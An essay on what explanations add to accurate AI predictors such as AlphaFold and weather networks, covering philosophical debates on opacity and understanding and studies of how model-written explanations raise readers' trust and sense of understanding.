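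## What an explanation adds to an accurate predictor

Drug developers use the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts, although nobody has a general theory of why proteins fold as they do. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what such a theory would add if the predicted structures are accurate, partly because they have different uses in mind. Someone who needs the shape of one protein needs an explanation less than someone who wants to know what would happen to a protein unlike any in the training data.

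### Discoveries that don't depend on the network

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that a network's opacity often doesn't matter, because scientists can use its output to decide what to investigate and then justify the result in another way. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are true. For example, a chemist may get an idea from a dream and later justify it with an experiment.

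Duede's clearest example comes from mathematics. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric. Others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected, but they had no precise conjecture. Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. Three of the geometric quantities accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. After some specially constructed knots broke their first version, they revised it and proved that for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of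 knots),

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is a constant. Roughly, the signature is half the slope, and the right-hand side limits the error. The proof makes no use of the network. A much worse network might have led to the same theorem, which would be just as certain.

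Duede's other example is about earthquakes, where hypotheses can't be settled by mathematical proof. DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks would occur. The network had an AUC of 0.85, while the best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gap showed that aftershock locations were far more predictable than the theory implied. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

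Duede regards this as a route to a better theory of aftershocks. On its own, the match with the stress measures explains the model, because it shows what the network's predictions track. Geophysicists still have to determine whether the same measures explain aftershocks. Duede's argument allows for this, since he holds that the network's accuracy only gives researchers a reason to look for a revised theory, which then needs its own support. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, calls the usefulness of networks in discovery uncontroversial. The disagreement is about cases where people rely on a prediction that nobody checks independently.

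### Structures that nobody checks

AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million protein structures by 2024. The main archive of structures, most of them determined by experiment, held about 170,000 in 2020. Checking each prediction would be impractical and would defeat the purpose of making it. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most scientists who use the predicted structures take them at face value.

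In drug discovery, for example, a program can use a predicted structure to generate molecules that might bind to the protein. Chemists then test some of the molecules in the laboratory, but not the structure. Duede's account fits this fairly well, because the laboratory test shows whether a molecule works even if the structure that suggested it was wrong. But if a wrong structure leads the program to pass over a good molecule, the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody tests that molecule.

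Scientists also treat the structures as findings in their own right, since determining them was the purpose of AlphaFold. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* asks whether such a prediction can count as scientific knowledge, and sets out three claims that conflict in this case:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
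3. Nothing that is inaccessible to every human can be scientific knowledge.

On the second claim, astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the mechanics behind the prediction. By contrast, if a guru had a good record of predicting discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes, hardly anyone would call the guru's next prediction scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, it holds that something can be scientific knowledge even if it is in no individual's mind. On this view, AlphaFold may have found a principle of protein folding that can be part of scientific knowledge even though no human can read it.

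This solution works only if AlphaFold has found such a principle. That is doubtful, because large changes to a protein's amino acids hardly affect the latest version's predictions. If the network relies largely on memorised structures, there may be no hidden principle to know, and the second claim would then exclude AlphaFold's predictions.

A simpler solution is to weaken the second claim, so that a long record of accurate predictions for similar proteins can support a new prediction. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares this to a lottery, where someone with one ticket in a million can know the odds but can't know that the ticket will lose. The comparison is a fair objection to calling any single predicted structure known. The objection matters less to a drug developer, who can act on a high probability and use AlphaFold's confidence scores to decide which structures to check.

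Without a theory, AlphaFold's users also can't describe how the chain moves into its final shape. They can't work out from the predicted structure how the protein would behave in a hotter or more acidic solution, even though its natural shape depends on such conditions. And they have little basis for trusting predictions about heavily mutated proteins, because AlphaFold's record of accuracy comes mostly from natural ones. A theory of what each amino acid contributes to stability could help with all three problems.

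### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Sullivan (2022) argues that the main limit on how much a network helps people understand the world is missing evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the network's complexity or opacity. She gives the example of a climate program that needs to calculate factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Programmers can write this calculation in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the program uses. Sullivan argues that researchers similarly know enough about a network from how its developers trained and tested it, and from methods that highlight the parts of an input that matter to an answer.

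The pneumonia project gives her view some support. The rule about asthma was readable but still misleading, and to recognise the problem, people needed knowledge of hospitals that they could not have got by inspecting the program. But they also had to be able to read the rule to see that anything was wrong with it.

Räz and Beisbart object that a network is very unlike a factorial. Anyone can state what a factorial is and leave the method to the program, but nobody can state in the same way what a network that recognises handwritten digits computes. Even if its images are only 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. People know the right answer for the images they have labelled, but they have no short description that covers the rest. Methods that highlight parts of an image describe how the network responds to small changes in that image, so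 they don't provide such a description. Some even produce similar pictures after researchers scramble the network's weights.

Räz and Beisbart also question what Sullivan means by understanding. If a network only has to suggest a possible cause or a promising line of research, they agree that current networks are good enough, but they consider this a weak claim. If understanding requires knowing why something actually happens, they think ignorance of the network does get in the way, because the network may succeed by using accidental correlations. They add that link uncertainty and opacity are hard to separate, because researchers who learn which features a network relies on learn about both the network and its link to the world.

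In later work, Sullivan still describes opacity as largely an external problem of connecting a model to its target, though she includes the high-level features that the model relies on. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she moves closer to her critics. She argues that when inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false conclusion, is greater, scientists need both stronger external validation and more transparency. That seems right for medicine, where a wrong conclusion can kill someone.

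#### A forecast without a reason

Beisbart develops the objection with a weather network. Weyn and colleagues (2021) trained networks on past weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and the networks' forecasts were only slightly worse than a leading conventional model's. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Beisbart holds that a meteorologist can understand from this why the storm occurs only if the network contains an explanation that is at least roughly correct, and the meteorologist accepts that explanation for good reasons and can reason with it. For example, the meteorologist should be able to say whether the storm would still have formed in drier air.

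The network's forecasting record supports a much weaker claim, that tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way the network calculates. A conventional model uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, including in systems unrelated to weather. Nobody knows whether the weather network contains anything comparable. Even with excellent evidence linking its forecasts to real weather, the meteorologist would still have no explanation. This seems to be the most serious problem for Sullivan's account.

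Beisbart accepts that researchers sometimes find an explanation inside a network, as when symbolic regression recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of the solar system. But he calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built much of Newton's mechanics into the network.

Experiments on a predictor can also supply part of an explanation, even if no one examines its internal workings. Beisbart describes work by Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), who trained a model to reproduce the Earth's average temperature. They ran it with and without the human influence on the climate, and it reproduced the observed warming only with the human influence. This suggests that human activity is at least a partial cause. The inference can fail if the altered input merely accompanies a cause that is missing from the data. For example, someone who altered the barometer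 readings in a storm predictor might conclude that barometers cause storms. Researchers therefore need to know a good deal about the likely causes beforehand.

AlphaFold is a hard case for both sides. Very good evidence links its predicted structures to real proteins, yet AlphaFold has not led anyone to a principle of folding. Sullivan could reply that this evidence covers only the protein's final shape, and that no evidence links the network's layers to how the chain moves as it folds. Link uncertainty would then explain the lack of understanding, as her account holds. But researchers have to find out what the layers do before they can look for such a link, so at least in this case they can't reduce link uncertainty without also reducing opacity.

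### Theories that carry over to new problems

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives a more practical reason to want explanations, describing a theory as a compressed account of many observations. Hodgkin and Huxley's theory of the nerve impulse, for example, has only four variables. Sodium flows into the cell quickly, potassium flows out slowly, and together these flows produce the impulse. The theory is short enough for a scientist to work through mentally, and short theories often apply to problems outside the data that suggested them. For instance, models of how people make simple decisions came from perception experiments and later helped explain the activity of single neurons.

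Newton's law of gravitation shows what it means for a theory to carry over. A stone near the Earth's surface accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at

9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second squared

This is the acceleration needed to keep the Moon in its orbit. A predictor trained only on falling stones could predict the fall of other stones perfectly, but it would give us no reason to expect this figure.

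The essay claims that Newton barely improved on the accuracy of Ptolemy's epicycles, and that the gain was in compression. This leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses were already very accurate before Newton. It also understates how much Newton's law of gravitation improved prediction. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used small departures of Uranus from its expected path to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. A predictor trained on the positions of Uranus might have learned to correct for the departures without giving anyone a reason to look for another planet.

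The essay argues that a predictor without the underlying principle can't be applied to new problems. Its main evidence is the orbit transformer, which predicted the planets' motion accurately but failed to learn Newton's law. The essay acknowledges that most people would probably be satisfied with predictions alone if they led to better drugs. The US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation together spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts agency, and scientists' enjoyment of understanding isn't why the public pays for this.

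AlphaFold only partly fits this argument. The Transmitter describes it as replacing the step where understanding would have happened, but it does work on some new problems, such as ranking candidate structures and designing amino acid sequences, though not on heavily mutated proteins. So a predictor can work on new problems, but users have to test it to find out which ones, whereas a theory usually gives them some reason to expect success or failure in advance.

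There may also be no short theory of folding. A protein has thousands of atoms, and their combined effect may not reduce to a few variables the way a nerve impulse does. The value of compression is still a reason to look for a short theory, but a false one would be worse than none if people relied on it in cases where the predictor is right.

### What generated explanations do to readers

A correct explanation can add all this, but readers often can't tell whether a generated explanation is correct. They may judge it by whether they feel they understand. Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), who warned that this feeling has often accompanied explanations that explain very little.

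In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that developers use to explain a model's predictions, such as a circuit board with the suspicious area highlighted. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants saw the charts alone first, and the other half saw them with the explanations first. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they felt they understood how the model works and how much they trusted its prediction.

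| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with generated explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The gains of 0.35 and 0.26 points are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, though the rise in trust for one chart could have been chance. The ratings rose more among people who rarely used such charts. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older model, GPT-4o, produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30, so there is no sign that the newer model's explanations gave readers a stronger sense of understanding.

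Participants rated their own understanding, but nobody tested it by asking them what a chart showed, what the model would predict for a different case, or whether a prediction was wrong. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have helped people understand the charts or may only have given them an illusion of understanding. In a statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But participants gave the two ratings together, and someone who liked the text could have rated both higher.

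The explanations also did more than interpret the charts, because the prompt asked GPT-5.6 Sol to present each chart as support for human decisions and to mention any known improvement in accuracy. The circuit board text cited an earlier study in which highlighted images raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help readers understand how the model reached its answer. The circuit board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest gains in trust. It is also unclear how carefully participants read the explanations. The circuit board text is nearly 200 words long, yet participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time on the chart.

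*LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024) had found a similar preference in a pilot study with 20 people. Participants saw bar charts and model-written texts about the same predictions, and rated the texts higher for helping them understand the algorithm (4.44 against 4.07) and know when to trust it (3.86 against 3.09). The researchers had chosen the texts they rated best, so the study couldn't show whether readers notice mistakes. Their ratings suggest that fluency would be a poor guide to correctness. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-3.5's texts scored slightly higher than GPT-4's for fluency (0.81 against 0.78) but much lower for correctness (1.21 against 1.79).

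#### Trust and correct decisions

More trust helps only if people trust the right predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and chooses the opposite answer for the rest. With explanations, the same user accepts 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. The user ends up with 80 correct answers in both cases.

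| | Answers accepted | User's correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 80 | 70 + 10 = 80 |
| With explanations | 96 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

The user trusts the model much more but doesn't make better decisions. A survey of trust would show an improvement, while a test of error detection would show that the user now catches only two of the model's 20 mistakes, down from ten.

Experiments that measure decisions have had mixed results. The factory inspectors found 93% of defects with the highlighted images, compared with 82% without them, and were no slower. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance overall, though the benefit seems to depend on the task, the kind of explanation and the user's expertise. But those results don't show that a fluent text about a chart has the same effect. When students read GPT-4's explanations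 of its own answers, their confidence rose much more than their ability to predict the model.

False explanations can do harm even when the prediction is right. Truss and colleagues cite research in which people given correct advice with an incorrect explanation picked up faulty reasoning and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. In the pneumonia project, a correct forecast with the explanation "asthma protects the lungs" would have been more dangerous than the forecast alone.

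A simple change to the experiment by Truss and colleagues would distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. Some participants would receive an explanation that reverses what the chart shows, such as by calling the least important area of the circuit board the most important. If their ratings rose as much as everyone else's, the ratings would not be measuring understanding. Participants could then inspect new boards, including some the model had misjudged, while researchers counted how many of the model's errors each participant caught.

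### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists can be misled in the same way. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools may lead researchers to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, researchers believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do because a tool predicts or describes it well. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. In the illusion of objectivity, they overlook that a tool reflects its developers' viewpoints and its training data. Messeri and Crockett worry that whole fields could come to favour the same methods and questions, making these mistakes harder to notice.

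The brain experiment with generated phrases shows how the first illusion can arise and how researchers can guard against it. Every phrase looked like an explanation of the brain until the second scan showed which ones failed.

Such checks help less with the illusion of exploratory breadth. A proof can establish that the conjecture about knots is true, but it can't show which conjectures mathematicians neglected because they had no large dataset to train a network on. Similarly, the research on human choices can't detect patterns that Centaur misses. Researchers would have to look for those patterns without the predictor, and its accuracy gives them less reason to try.
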